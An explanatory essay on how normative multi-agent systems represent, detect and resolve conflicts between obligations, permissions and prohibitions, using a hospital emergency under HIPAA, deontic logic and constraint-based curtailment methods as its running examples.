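# Norm conflicts in multi-agent systems: detecting and refining permissions, prohibitions and obligations that clash in an emergency

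## Norms, agents and the hospital emergency

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. An agent may be a person, an organisation, or a program that acts for either. Unlike ordinary software components, agents are autonomous, which means that each one decides for itself what to do and the system's designer can only influence that decision. A normative multi-agent system also has explicit rules, called norms, about what the agents must do, must not do and may do.

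Two norms may require incompatible actions, or one may permit what the other forbids. Such a norm conflict can stay hidden until circumstances expose it. Emergencies expose many of these conflicts because people mostly write rules with ordinary days in mind.

*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) collects the results of a research seminar. Its opening chapter, by Tina Balke and six co-authors, gives the usual reason for governing agents by rules they can break. Designers want their agents to be autonomous, but they also want the system as a whole to behave well. Human societies have the same problem and handle it partly through norms. A norm needs at least two parties, and Balke and her co-authors count the regular behaviour of an individual alone as habit. On their account, norms, like money, belong to social reality, the part of the world that exists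 only because people agree that it does. A norm therefore cannot physically stop anyone the way a locked door can.

An agent may have good reason to violate a norm. For example, a physician may have to breach a patient's privacy to save the patient's life. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2017), in *KONT*, point out that we may well prefer the breach. A model in which every agent always complies cannot represent this choice, so it offers no guidance on what should happen after the breach. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2019), in *Desen*, criticize some earlier work on verification for including agents in the model but assuming that they obey every norm that applies to them.

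### Writing a norm down

Both papers use one form for every norm:

n(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)

The subject is the party whom the norm binds or entitles, and the object is the party towards whom it does so. The antecedent is the condition under which the norm applies, and the consequent is the act or state that the norm is about. Both are logical expressions made up of simple statements, such as *emergency* or *consent*, combined or modified where necessary by "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The letter n stands for the type of norm: c for a commitment, p for a prohibition and a for an authorisation. A commitment is an obligation that the subject owes to a particular party.

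The table gives an example of each type from the hospital scenario. EHR means access to the patient's electronic health record, and PHI means protected health information, the US legal term for patient data that hospitals must keep private.

| Norm | In words | Violated when | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| c(physician, hospital, emergency, operate) | In an emergency, the physician must operate on patients | the physician fails to operate | physician to hospital |
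| p(physician, hospital, true, share_PHI_thirdparty) | The physician must never pass patient data to others | the physician discloses the data | physician to hospital |
| a(physician, hospital, consent, EHR ∨ operate) | Once the patient consents, the physician may open the record and may operate | something keeps the physician from either act | hospital to physician |

The antecedent "true" in the prohibition means that the norm has no condition and applies always.

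The authorisation reverses the direction of accountability by putting a duty on the party that grants it. Once the patient has consented, the hospital is accountable if the physician cannot get at the record. Kafalı and colleagues deliberately depart here from traditional deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), in which a permission can never be violated. Everyday permissions also work the traditional way, so if a guest may use the garden and finds the gate locked, nobody has broken the permission.

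*KONT* describes this duty as a prohibition that the authorisation places on the hospital, while *Desen* describes it as a commitment by the hospital. The difference matters when a server fails. A hospital that only has to refrain from blocking the physician has arguably done nothing wrong, but one that has committed itself to keeping access open has broken that commitment. Both papers also use the word *ensuring* when they say that nothing should block the physician, which favours the stricter reading.

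### The states of a norm

Whether a norm requires anything yet depends on what has happened so far, so Kafalı and colleagues give each norm a state. They treat events as permanent, so once the physician has operated, it stays true that the physician has operated. They also define a complement for every event, which means that the event never happens. In the branching-time logic they use, the complement of an event ev is AG ¬ev, which says that in all possible futures (A), at every later moment (G), ev does not occur. Complements can express deadlines. If *operate* means "operate within the set interval", its complement becomes true when the interval runs out and nobody has operated.

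The physician's commitment to operate in an emergency is conditional while there is no emergency. When an emergency occurs, the antecedent holds and the commitment becomes detached, meaning it is in force. It is satisfied if the physician then operates in time, and violated if the interval runs out first. A conditional commitment expires if its antecedent can no longer come true, although for an antecedent like *emergency* that may never happen. Satisfied, violated and expired are all final states.

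An agent violates a prohibition by bringing about its consequent, whereas doing so would fulfil an obligation. The ban on disclosing patient data has the antecedent "true", so it is in force from the start and cannot expire. A physician who has kept silent for ten years has not finished complying with it and can still violate it as long as disclosure remains possible.

The authorisation's antecedent is the patient's consent. An unconscious patient cannot consent, and Kafalı and colleagues use this case to show how a norm expires. The same disaster therefore puts the commitment to operate in force and ends the authorisation to operate. The hospital no longer owes the physician access to the record or the operating theatre, just when the physician owes the hospital an operation. The expiry does not by itself forbid the operation. Someone reading the two norms side by side on an ordinary day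 would probably not notice this conflict.

### Regulation and regimentation

Norms and technical controls are the two ways to steer what happens in the hospital. A technical control is software that makes an act possible or impossible, whatever the agent decides. *Desen* therefore divides the system into a social tier, which holds the agents and the norms between them, and a technical tier, which holds the software components and the controls on their use. Kafalı and colleagues use two terms from a 1993 paper by Jones and Sergot, *regulation* for when a breach remains possible and someone is accountable for it, perhaps facing a sanction, and *regimentation* for when the software makes the breach impossible.

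The hospital uses both. It uses regimentation in its record system, which opens a patient's file to a physician only if the patient has consented. Physicians cannot override this. But no software can stop a physician who has read the file from describing it to a stranger, so the hospital has to rely on a prohibition and on the physician knowing that a breach has consequences.

Regimentation stops justified and unjustified acts alike, though it may still be the safer choice on an ordinary day. *Desen* assumes, for example, that physicians cannot log in to their computers during a power failure. A surgeon who is locked out cannot break the rule and explain later, as one could with a norm. Designers can build in exceptions. In the hospital example, the record system opens the files of all emergency patients once a national emergency is declared in the area the hospital serves. But someone has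 to have foreseen the situation, and such an exception governs only the software. It does not settle how a physician should consult a colleague about a patient while protecting that patient's privacy, which is the question Kafalı and colleagues raise against relying on access control alone.

### The emergency at the hospital

Both papers take their running example from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the statute behind US health-privacy rules. The example's five parties are the hospital, its physicians, outside physicians, patients and their families.

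On an ordinary day, the hospital's physicians identify themselves to its servers before opening a record, and they need a patient's consent before operating or sharing the patient's data with the family. A patient may also ask for confidential communications, which in the example bars the physician from discussing the case with a colleague.

Then a public emergency nearby leaves several unconscious patients needing immediate operations, and the hospital does not have enough physicians. Disaster guidelines from the American College of Emergency Physicians include expanding staff capacity and relaxing privacy requirements, and the hospital does both. It recruits outside physicians and gives them temporary credentials. It also lets physicians tell families how the patients are without asking for the patients' consent, which they cannot give while unconscious. In *KONT*'s terms, the hospital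 has moved from one operating mode (regular practice) to another (medical emergency). A mode is a situation described by what the agents can do in it; for example, patients can give consent in regular practice but not in this emergency.

The new staff create a risk because they do not normally work at the hospital but can now read its patients' records. The hospital must therefore forbid the outside physicians to disclose patient data. Yet in the same example, a staff physician may share a patient's data with an outside physician, who may then inform the family. Taken literally, these rules both permit and forbid the outside physician to inform the patient's mother. Relatives are presumably meant to be an exception to the ban, but the informal description does not include that exception, and a program applying these rules would need it to be explicit.

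### What the law provides

The real rules are more detailed than the example, and in places more permissive. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) administers the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which binds hospitals, other health care providers and health insurers. HHS (2026) published the terms of an emergency waiver for Hawaii in April 2026, after storms, floods and landslides there in March. For a hospital that the waiver covers, HHS does not penalise failures to comply with five provisions:

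- the duty to obtain a patient's agreement before speaking with family members or friends involved in the patient's care;
- the duty to honour a request to opt out of the facility directory;
- the duty to distribute a notice of privacy practices;
- the patient's right to request privacy restrictions;
- the patient's right to request confidential communications.

According to HHS's *Is the HIPAA Privacy Rule suspended during a national or public health emergency?*, the waiver requires the President to declare an emergency or disaster and the Secretary of HHS to declare a public health emergency. It applies only during the declared period, and only to hospitals in the emergency area that have activated a disaster protocol. At those hospitals, it covers all patients for up to 72 hours from the start of the protocol. If either declaration ends sooner, the hospital must immediately return to full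 compliance, including for patients already in its care.

The Secretary waives the penalties for breaking the Privacy Rule, but the rule itself remains in force. Congress created this power in 2004, and the statute, as quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *COVID-19 and HIPAA*, refers to "sanctions and penalties" that arise from noncompliance. The hospital still has a duty to ask the patient and can still breach it, but the federal government will not punish the breach. Such a waiver is much weaker than an authorisation in the sense of *Desen*, which gives the physician a claim to be let through. The example conflates the two when it says HIPAA's rules are "waived to authorize physicians" to inform the family.

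The storms in Hawaii lasted from 10 to 24 March. The Secretary declared the public health emergency on 21 April, with effect from 10 March, and waived the penalties in connection with it. A hospital that started its disaster protocol during the storms had used up its 72 hours by 27 March at the latest, more than three weeks before the declaration. Its staff could not have consulted the waiver while deciding whom to talk to, so for them it could only work as forgiveness afterwards.

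They had less need of it than the research example suggests, because the Privacy Rule allows a good many emergency disclosures with no waiver at all. HHS lists these among others:

- **Treatment.** A hospital may disclose whatever is necessary to treat the patient, or to treat someone else. This includes consultation between providers and referral.
- **Family and friends.** If a patient is unconscious or incapacitated, a provider may share relevant information with people involved in the patient's care, provided that the provider judges this to be in the patient's best interests. The provider may tell an elderly patient's adult child what bears on the present emergency, but generally not unrelated medical history.
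- **Disaster relief.** A hospital may give information to organisations such as the American Red Cross so that they can notify families, and it need not ask the patient first if asking would interfere with the response.
- **Imminent danger.** Providers may inform anyone in a position to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat, within the limits of other law and professional ethics.

Hospitals may also report to public health authorities.

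So US law allows a provider to share information with an unconscious patient's family without a waiver, contrary to the example's central scene. Even in ordinary practice, the law does not always require express consent, since it can be enough for the provider to reasonably infer that the patient does not object. Outside physicians brought in to treat the injured can also see the relevant records without a waiver, because that is disclosure for treatment. These simplifications do little harm to the research, which uses the example to try out a method, but a hospital that copied its norms from the example would withhold information that it is free to share.

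The law is stricter in one respect. Hospitals must maintain their safeguards during an emergency, and they should continue to limit internal access to staff who need the information for their work. A record system that opened every emergency patient's file to every physician would be hard to reconcile with that limit.

Some of these details may change under a revision of the Privacy Rule that HHS announced in November 2026. The revision takes effect in January 2027, with compliance due by that July. According to the law firm Fenwick, the original proposal replaced the "professional judgment" standard for incapacitated patients with a "good faith belief" standard, which would presumably be easier to meet. The summary in the National Law Review's *HHS Finalizes Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026) does not list that change among those adopted, and it mentions no changes to the emergency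 waiver.

The 72-hour limit is hard to express in this notation. In *KONT*, Kafalı and colleagues deliberately leave time out, so a statement such as *emergency* stays true once it becomes true. A norm with the antecedent *emergency* would therefore still apply after the waiver had lapsed. To match the law, a modeller would need at least one more statement, such as *waiver_ended*, and would have to write the antecedent as emergency ∧ ¬waiver_ended.

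## What counts as a conflict between norms

Researchers define a conflict between norms in more than one way, and whether the outside physician's permission to inform the patient's mother conflicts with the ban on disclosing patient data depends on the definition used.

### The test of joint compliance

On the traditional definition, two norms conflict when the party they bind cannot comply with both. Hill (1987), in *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict*, explains how to apply this test, although he thinks it too narrow. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, he describes what would be true if each norm's addressee obeyed it, and calls this description the norm's obedience statement. The obedience statement for "killing is prohibited" is "killing is not done". Commands are arguably neither true nor false, but obedience statements are descriptions, so they can contradict each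 other. Two norms conflict if and only if their obedience statements are logically inconsistent.

Hill's clearest example is the Sheriff of Middlesex, who in 1840 held the proceeds of a forced sale. One authority ordered him to pay the money to a creditor, and another ordered him not to. Hill considers such direct conflicts rare.

The hospital has two norms that conflict only in an emergency. One is the physicians' commitment to operate in an emergency, and the other is a rule against operating without the patient's consent, which can be written as p(physician, hospital, ¬consent, operate). If an injured patient is awake and agrees, only the commitment is in force, and the physician operates. If the patient is unconscious, both norms are in force. Their obedience statements are then "the physician operates" and "the physician does not operate", which cannot both be true. Whether norms conflict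 therefore depends on which ones are in force in a given situation and whether the agent can comply with all of them there.

Kafalı and colleagues build a version of this test into *KONT*. They call a set of norms consistent if it never forbids an agent to do something that it also commits or authorises the agent to do. Formally, a set is inconsistent if it contains a prohibition whose antecedent follows from the antecedent of a commitment or authorisation with the same consequent. The two hospital norms fail this test, but only because Kafalı and colleagues also assume that a set containing a norm contains every weaker version of it. *Emergency* alone does not entail ¬*consent*, but a commitment to operate in any emergency includes a commitment to operate in an emergency without consent, and the antecedent of this narrower commitment does entail ¬*consent*.

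Read literally, the same assumption would find a conflict in the rules of a hospital that authorises operations with consent and forbids them without. The weaker versions of that authorisation include one with the impossible antecedent consent ∧ ¬consent, which entails anything, including the prohibition's condition, ¬consent. Presumably a modeller should leave such cases out.

### One surgeon, two patients

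Suppose the hospital has one surgeon and two patients, A and B, who both need surgery within the hour. The surgeon has a commitment towards the hospital to operate on each patient. These commitments conflict because one surgeon cannot perform both operations in an hour. The statements "the surgeon operates on A" and "the surgeon operates on B" do not contradict each other, since both could be true if the surgeon had more time.

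Hill's full definition covers this by also counting norms as conflicting if their obedience statements, together with other true statements, lead to an inconsistency. His example is a Liverpool bus driver in a 1939 case, who had a duty to drive carefully and a duty to keep to the timetable. Hill supposes, for illustration, that nobody could drive the fifteen-mile route safely in an hour and a quarter, and that the timetable allowed an hour and ten minutes. Under those assumptions the driver could not fulfil both duties, even though careful driving and punctuality are not opposites.

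Goble (2013), in *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, generalises this to any number of duties. In his account, an agent faces a conflict when it ought to do several things and can do each of them but not all. If three patients are waiting and the surgeon has time for only two operations, any two of the three commitments are compatible, so a program that compares norms two at a time would miss the conflict.

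*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2017), separates direct from indirect conflicts. In a direct conflict, one norm requires an act and another forbids it, so a program can find the conflict by comparing the two formulas. Finding an indirect conflict also requires knowledge of the domain. In the survey's schematic example, an agent must do q and must not do p, in a domain where doing q implies doing p. In the hospital, q could be consulting an outside specialist about a patient and p could be disclosing the patient's data to an outsider. The two formulas have no statement in common, so somebody has to tell the program that consulting the specialist involves disclosing some of the patient's data.

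*KONT*'s consistency condition compares only norms about the same proposition, so it detects the conflict over consent but not the ones involving the consultation or the two patients. Other detection methods use facts about the domain, but someone has to supply those facts.

The direction of the entailment also matters. *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* (Glavaničová and Pascucci, 2020) counts an obligation and a prohibition as conflicting if either the required act or the forbidden act entails the other. That seems too broad. Suppose a physician must inform the family and must not inform them by email. Informing them by email entails informing them, yet the physician can comply with both norms by telephoning. Complying with both is impossible only if the required act entails the forbidden one.

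### When one of the norms is a permission

The outside physician who may inform the mother but must not disclose anything can comply with every norm by saying nothing, because a permission does not have to be used. A permission also has no obvious obedience statement, since no one can disobey it. The test of joint compliance therefore detects no conflict here.

According to Santos and colleagues, Elhag and co-authors (2000) use "conflict" only for an obligation against a prohibition, where a violation is certain, and call a permission against a prohibition an "inconsistency". The introduction to Santos and colleagues' own survey lists the permission against the prohibition among the most common conflicts. Yet the survey defines a conflict as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another, and a physician who stays silent violates neither norm.

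Hart wanted to count such cases as conflicts, so he replaced obedience in the test with "conformity" and said that a person conforms to a permission by using it. The conformity statement for a permission to kill is then "killing is done", which contradicts the obedience statement for a ban on killing. Hill agrees with Hart's conclusion but not his argument. He argues that a person who declines to use a permission also acts in line with it, so every permission should have two conformity statements, only one of which contradicts the ban. He also objects that conforming to a permission is no clearer an idea than obeying one.

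His own proposal drops compliance as the general criterion and asks what each norm is for. He borrows a picture from the jurist Hans Kelsen, who compared conflicting norms to two forces that act on one point in different directions. Hill's version has two players striking the same billiard ball at the same moment, each aiming at a different pocket, with the likely result that the ball reaches neither. On this view norms conflict when one of them interferes with the intended functioning of another. Hill distinguishes three kinds:

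- **Contradiction.** The norms fail the test of joint compliance, as with the sheriff and the bus driver.
- **Collision.** At least one of the norms is a permission or confers a legal power, and one norm thwarts the working of the other. Hill cites a US Supreme Court case about the company Bildisco. Labour law required management to bargain in good faith with the union, while bankruptcy law appeared to let an insolvent company cancel its union contract.
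- **Competition.** The laws of two jurisdictions contend for application to one case. A Virginia wife wanted to sue her husband over a car accident in Kentucky, where spouses could not sue each other over such injuries. Virginia had abolished that immunity, but it also had a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs.

The outside physician's two norms collide. The hospital permits the physician to speak because it wants families to know what has happened, and a cautious physician who obeys the ban defeats that purpose without breaking a rule. Hill adds that a collision is only potential until somebody uses the permission or the power, so an agent can always avoid one. This fits poorly with his own definition, since the permission fails to serve its purpose when the physician doesn't use it.

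He goes further and says two permissions can conflict, either because using one rules out using the other or because the policies behind them work against each other. For example, a government may give tax credits for saving fuel and also deregulate natural gas, which makes gas cheaper and encourages people to burn more of it. Few bodies of law are likely to be free of such conflicts, so a designer who treated each one as a fault would have too many to fix.

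The better definition depends on who is asking. The physician wants to know whether there is a way to stay within the rules, which the test of joint compliance can determine. The hospital's administrators want families to be informed, so they consider a permission that nobody dares to use a defect. This kind of defect is harder to detect automatically because the notation for norms does not record what a norm is for. *KONT* supplies part of this information by listing desired and undesired outcomes separately from the norms.

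### Weak permission, strong permission and authorisation

A permission can conflict with a prohibition only if some norm explicitly grants the permission. Such a permission is called strong, while an act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. Suppose that no hospital rule mentions moving a patient's bed into the corridor. Physicians are then weakly permitted to do it. If the hospital later forbids it, the weak permission ends, and there is no conflict because the prohibition is the only norm about the act. But if a written rule allows physicians to inform families, that rule remains in force when someone adds a ban on disclosure, and the two rules have to be reconciled.

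Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, hold that strong permission implies weak permission but not the reverse. They reason that one can conclude from a permissive norm that an act is permitted only if no prohibition applies or the permissive norm prevails over the prohibition. This concerns the conclusion one draws after weighing the norms. The rule book itself may well contain both a norm that permits an act and one that prohibits it.

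According to Sven Ove Hansson in *The Varieties of Permission*, people who say that an act is permitted usually mean that one may either do it or not, while formal philosophy mostly uses a sense in which an obligatory act is also permitted. The hospital both commits and authorises the physician to operate. These two norms are compatible in the formal sense, but they would clash in the everyday sense because a physician who must operate is not free to refrain.

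An authorisation, as Kafalı and colleagues define it, also binds the hospital. It therefore has an obedience statement, which a strong permission lacks, but that statement is about the hospital. Suppose the hospital authorises physicians to open patients' records in an emergency, but also has a duty to its patients to keep their records closed to anyone without their consent. An unconscious patient arrives who cannot consent. The hospital complies with the authorisation only if the record is open to the physician, and with the duty only if it is closed. The hospital therefore faces a contradiction in Hill's sense, whereas the physician can comply with every norm by not opening the record.

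The hospital also cannot rely on nobody trying to open the record, because a closed record violates the authorisation whether or not anybody tries. Not using the permission, which Hill sees as a way out of every collision, therefore does not resolve this one.

The case is less clear if the opposing norm binds the physician instead. Suppose the hospital authorises the outside physician to inform families and forbids the same physician to disclose patient data, but does not lock anything. The hospital broke its own authorisation by issuing the ban if the threat of a sanction counts as blocking, but not if only actual prevention counts. Kafalı and colleagues avoid the question by treating any set of norms with both rules as inconsistent, just as they treat an obligation that conflicts with a prohibition. They compare only consistent sets, so a hospital has to remove such clashes before it can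 use *KONT* to compare its options.

### Why standard deontic logic has no room for conflicts

One might expect the logic of obligation to be the natural tool for describing such situations. Standard deontic logic, the usual textbook system, adds an operator O to ordinary propositional logic. O(A) means that A is obligatory, O(¬A) means that A is forbidden, and "A is permitted" is short for ¬O(¬A), so the system has only weak permission. Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017), in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, list its principles. They are all the tautologies of propositional logic, the rule that B follows from A and A → B, and three principles about obligation:

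- **K:** O(A → B) → (O(A) → O(B)). If it is obligatory that A implies B, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory.
- **D:** O(A) → ¬O(¬A). If A is obligatory, then not-A is not obligatory.
- **Necessitation:** if A is a theorem of logic, then so is O(A).

Let A stand for "the physician operates on the unconscious patient". The hospital's norms make A obligatory and not-A obligatory, and a contradiction follows at once:

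1. O(A), from the commitment to operate in an emergency.
2. O(¬A), from the ban on operating without consent.
3. O(A) → ¬O(¬A), by D.
4. ¬O(¬A), from lines 1 and 3. This contradicts line 2.

Under this logic, the hospital's rules make the description of the hospital inconsistent. In classical logic, every statement follows from an inconsistent description, including the statement that there is no emergency. Permitting and prohibiting A is also inconsistent, because the permission ¬O(¬A) contradicts the prohibition O(¬A) even without D.

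Goble reaches the same result for the two patients by using two further principles. The first is aggregation, by which if A and B are each obligatory, then A ∧ B is obligatory. The second is that "ought" implies "can". If A and B are the two operations, O(A) and O(B) together imply O(A ∧ B), which in turn implies that the surgeon can perform both. The surgeon cannot perform both, so anyone who accepts both principles must deny that the surgeon had both obligations.

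The obvious repair is to give up D. Goble traces an early version of this to E. J. Lemmon, who in 1962 proposed dropping "ought implies can" and, in effect, D with it. The system that remains still has aggregation and a rule often called inheritance: if A logically entails B, then O(A) entails O(B). Both follow from K and necessitation. A conflict no longer produces a contradiction, but it produces something almost as bad:

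1. O(A).
2. O(¬A).
3. O(A ∧ ¬A), from lines 1 and 2 by aggregation.
4. (A ∧ ¬A) → B, a tautology for any B whatever, since a contradiction entails everything.
5. O(A ∧ ¬A) → O(B), from line 4 by inheritance.
6. O(B), from lines 3 and 5.

Since B can be anything, a physician with one pair of conflicting obligations is also obliged to publish every patient's record. Logicians call this deontic explosion. The system allows conflicts, but once it contains one, it cannot be used to tell what is obligatory from what is not.

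Line 3 is already suspicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that, in systems with K and inheritance, having two conflicting obligations is equivalent to being obliged to bring about a contradiction. That seems wrong, because the physician received two separate orders that each made sense, and nobody ordered the physician to both operate and not operate.

A popular alternative is to keep inheritance and give up aggregation, which blocks line 3 but also blocks some inferences we want. Suppose the physician must get agreement from either the patient or a relative, and must not wake the patient to ask. We would naturally infer that the physician must ask the relative, but without aggregation we cannot, because the conclusion follows only from the two obligations together. Giving up aggregation also doesn't resolve the clash between a permission and a prohibition, as long as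 "permitted" just means "not forbidden". Goble surveys further repairs, some of which restrict inheritance or weaken the underlying logic so that contradictions no longer entail everything. He thinks the simpler ones tend to be either too weak to support inferences we want or too strong to keep out those we don't.

### Conflicting norms, consistent obligations

Another response is to keep the logic of obligation unchanged but deny that it was meant to describe the norms themselves. Governatori and Rotolo distinguish norms from the obligations and permissions that norms generate. A norm links a condition to a consequence, and a legal system can contain both "if p, then q is forbidden" and "if p, then q is permitted". When p is true, both norms apply, and one has to work out what the agent may do. Governatori and Rotolo hold that norms can conflict without being inconsistent but that obligations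 and permissions cannot, so q cannot end up both forbidden and permitted.

We can then keep Principle D, because it governs only the conclusions. Lines 1 and 2 of the derivations above no longer follow directly from the hospital's rules. Under those rules, an emergency is a reason to conclude that the physician must operate, and missing consent is a reason to conclude the opposite. If the hospital ranks the duty to treat above the need for consent, we conclude only O(A).

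If there is no ranking, Governatori and Rotolo recommend drawing neither conclusion, because we do not know which one holds. This is reasonable for a judge who can wait for more arguments, but it is not much help to a surgeon with two dying patients. If we conclude neither that the surgeon must operate on A nor that the surgeon must operate on B, the surgeon might seem free to operate on neither.

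Goble discusses a better answer for this case. Philosophers often distinguish *prima facie* obligations, which other obligations can outweigh, from what one ought to do all things considered. When two *prima facie* obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other, many hold that the agent ought, all things considered, to fulfil one or the other. The surgeon must then operate on A or on B, and may choose which. Goble finds that the simplest theory of all-things-considered obligation, which keeps only those obligations that outweigh all their competitors, does not yield this conclusion. More elaborate theories do, but they help little with the patient who cannot consent, because they would imply only that the physician must either operate or not operate, which is true of everyone.

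The distinction between norms and obligations also leaves open how to judge an agent's conduct afterwards. Suppose the surgeon saves A, and B dies. All things considered, the surgeon did what was required. In *KONT* and *Desen*, however, whether a norm is violated depends on what happened, not on what the surgeon ought to have done on balance. The surgeon has therefore violated the commitment to operate on B and must answer for it to the hospital. Counting this as a violation may seem harsh, but it records that the hospital was one surgeon short.

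Glavaničová and Pascucci give a more general reason for keeping such conflicts visible. They object to an earlier logic in which an act that is both obligatory and forbidden comes out as neutral, because a neutral result gives nobody a reason to change anything. Their own system avoids deontic explosion and assigns such an act the value "conflicting", unless the norms come from different sources and one source takes precedence. In their example, an engineer testing software for a self-driving car finds that it sends the car incompatible instructions. The engineer should report this first, even with no idea how to fix it. Glavaničová and Pascucci add that the number of sources matters. If two authorities disagree, as the sheriff's did, the agent can still satisfy one of them completely. The hospital issued both the order to operate and the ban on operating without consent, so the physician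 cannot fully satisfy it, and the hospital has to revise its own rules.

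## Detecting conflicts before and during operation

A hospital has to find conflicting rules before it can revise them. A common approach is to look for overlap between a prohibition and an obligation or permission. Two such norms overlap if they apply to the same agent, concern the same act and have conditions that can hold at the same time.

### Comparing the scopes of two norms

*Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2009) builds a detection method from two standard tools. Unification finds values for the variables in two expressions that make the expressions identical. Constraint solving determines whether a list of conditions, such as X > 100 and X < 120, has a solution. In the paper's notation, a norm consists of a type (obligation, permission or prohibition), an agent, the agent's role, an act, and constraints on the details of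 the act. It also includes the times when the norm was declared, takes effect and expires.

Suppose the hospital has two norms about opening patients' records during the week of the emergency. Outside physicians may open records on wards 1 to 6 between 8:00 and 20:00. Nobody may open records on wards 4 to 9 between 18:00 and 22:00, because technicians back up the servers for those wards then. With P for permission and F for prohibition, the norms look like this:

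P(A : outside_physician) open(W, H), where 1 ≤ W ≤ 6 and 8 ≤ H ≤ 20

F(B : R) open(V, K), where 4 ≤ V ≤ 9 and 18 ≤ K ≤ 22

The capital letters are variables. A and B stand for any agent, R for any role, W and V for wards, and H and K for times of day. The program then takes three steps:

1. **Unify the norms.** Setting B = A, R = outside_physician, V = W and K = H makes the agent, the role and the act identical. If the prohibition applied only to nurses, or concerned printing records, this step would fail and there would be no conflict.
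2. **Combine the constraints.** W must lie between 1 and 6 and also between 4 and 9, and H between 8 and 20 and also between 18 and 22. These conditions have solutions, namely wards 4 to 6 from 18:00 to 20:00.
3. **Compare the periods of validity.** Both norms are in force all week, so the periods overlap.

The norms therefore conflict. For instance, one permits an outside physician to open a record on ward 5 at 19:00, and the other forbids it. If the technicians were backing up only wards 7 to 9, the second step would yield no solution, and the norms would not conflict.

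### Cutting out the overlap

Vasconcelos and his co-authors use the same calculation to remove the conflict. They narrow one of the norms until it no longer overlaps with the other, which they call curtailment. To curtail the prohibition, the program makes a separate copy of it for each of the permission's constraints, counting the role as one, and adds the negation of that constraint to the copy.

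| Constraint in the permission | Negation | Resulting prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| role = outside_physician | any other role | everyone except outside physicians, wards 4–9, 18:00–22:00 |
| W ≥ 1 | W < 1 | none, since the ban starts at ward 4 |
| W ≤ 6 | W > 6 | everyone, wards 7–9, 18:00–22:00 |
| H ≥ 8 | H < 8 | none, since the ban starts at 18:00 |
| H ≤ 20 | H > 20 | everyone, wards 4–9, after 20:00 and until 22:00 |

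The program discards the two empty versions and replaces the original ban with the other three. Keeping only one of the three would remove the conflict but lift more of the ban than necessary. If the hospital kept only the version for wards 7 to 9, for example, nurses could open records on ward 5 during a backup. Together, the three versions exempt only outside physicians on wards 4 to 6 between 18:00 and 20:00.

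The program could equally curtail the permission. Outside physicians could then open records on wards 1 to 3 until 20:00 and on wards 4 to 6 only before 18:00. The calculation gives no reason to prefer either repair, so the designer has to supply a policy for which norm to curtail. If no policy applies, the algorithm curtails the newer norm. An emergency permission will usually be newer than the rules it is meant to relax, so in a hospital without a policy, the algorithm would usually curtail the emergency permission and leave the ordinary rules intact.

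This default can also take a lot of computation. If a new norm conflicts with n existing norms that have c constraints each, curtailing it against the first can produce c versions. The program then has to curtail each of those against the next norm, and so on, producing up to cⁿ versions. With ten existing norms and five constraints each, that is 9,765,625 versions, whereas curtailing the ten existing norms instead would produce at most 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the worst case is unlikely in practice, because a new norm will rarely conflict with every existing one. That seems right for most norms, but an emergency rule meant to override many standing rules comes closer to the worst case.

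When the emergency ends, the hospital withdraws the permission and needs its original ban back. The program therefore keeps a history of every norm added. To remove a norm, it returns to the state before that norm was added and then adds the later ones again in order.

The method can report false conflicts involving obligations. Permissions and prohibitions normally cover every case in their range, but an obligation often requires only one act within its range. Suppose a physician must visit ward 5 once between 16:00 and 20:00, and must not enter it between 18:00 and 22:00. The two ranges overlap, so the program reports a conflict, but the physician can comply with both norms by visiting at 17:00.

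Vasconcelos and his co-authors' main example has the same problem. An agent must place a sensor on a grid where X is between 10 and 50 and Y between 5 and 45, and must not place it where X is between 5 and 60 and Y between 15 and 40. If the agent may choose the spot, it can use Y = 10 and break neither norm. In *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues present much the same method and acknowledge the limitation. They treat every norm as covering all the values in its range, but note that an obligation conventionally requires one act with one of the possible values.

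When an agent can choose a detail, such as the time of a visit, an obligation and a prohibition conflict only if the prohibition covers every option. If a ban on entering ward 5 leaves some suitable visiting times open, a program that curtails the ban weakens it unnecessarily. But when the agent cannot choose the circumstances, a single overlap is enough to cause a conflict.

### Conditions that sometimes coincide

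A physician chooses neither whether there is an emergency nor whether the patient has consented. Vasconcelos and his co-authors do not deal with norms that depend on such conditions, although they sketch an extension. Suppose the hospital has these two norms, written in the notation of *KONT*:

a(physician, hospital, emergency, inform_family)

p(physician, hospital, ¬consent, inform_family)

The hospital authorises the physician to inform the family in an emergency, and forbids the physician to inform them without the patient's consent. Both norms are in force only when there is an emergency and no consent. An overlap test finds this situation by checking whether *emergency* ∧ ¬*consent* can be true.

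Kafalı and colleagues' consistency test is narrower because it requires the authorisation's antecedent to entail the prohibition's antecedent. *Emergency* alone does not entail ¬*consent*, so the test detects no conflict between the two norms as written.

The test succeeds if we add the assumption that emergency patients cannot consent (*emergency* → ¬*consent*), because *emergency* then entails ¬*consent*. *KONT* already represents something close to this assumption, since its emergency mode leaves out the patient's capability to consent. But the definition of consistency does not refer to modes, so leaving out the capability does not affect consistency. The assumption is also not strictly true, since some emergency patients are awake and able to talk. An overlap test does not need it, because that test only requires that consent is sometimes missing.

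In theory, Kafalı and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a set of norms contains all weaker versions of its members, as they do for the commitment to operate. Under this assumption, if we leave out impossible antecedents, their test always agrees with the overlap test for norms about the same act. Whenever the antecedents of an authorisation and a prohibition can hold together, their conjunction is the antecedent of a weaker authorisation, and it entails the antecedent of the prohibition. A programmer who checks only the written norms loses this benefit.

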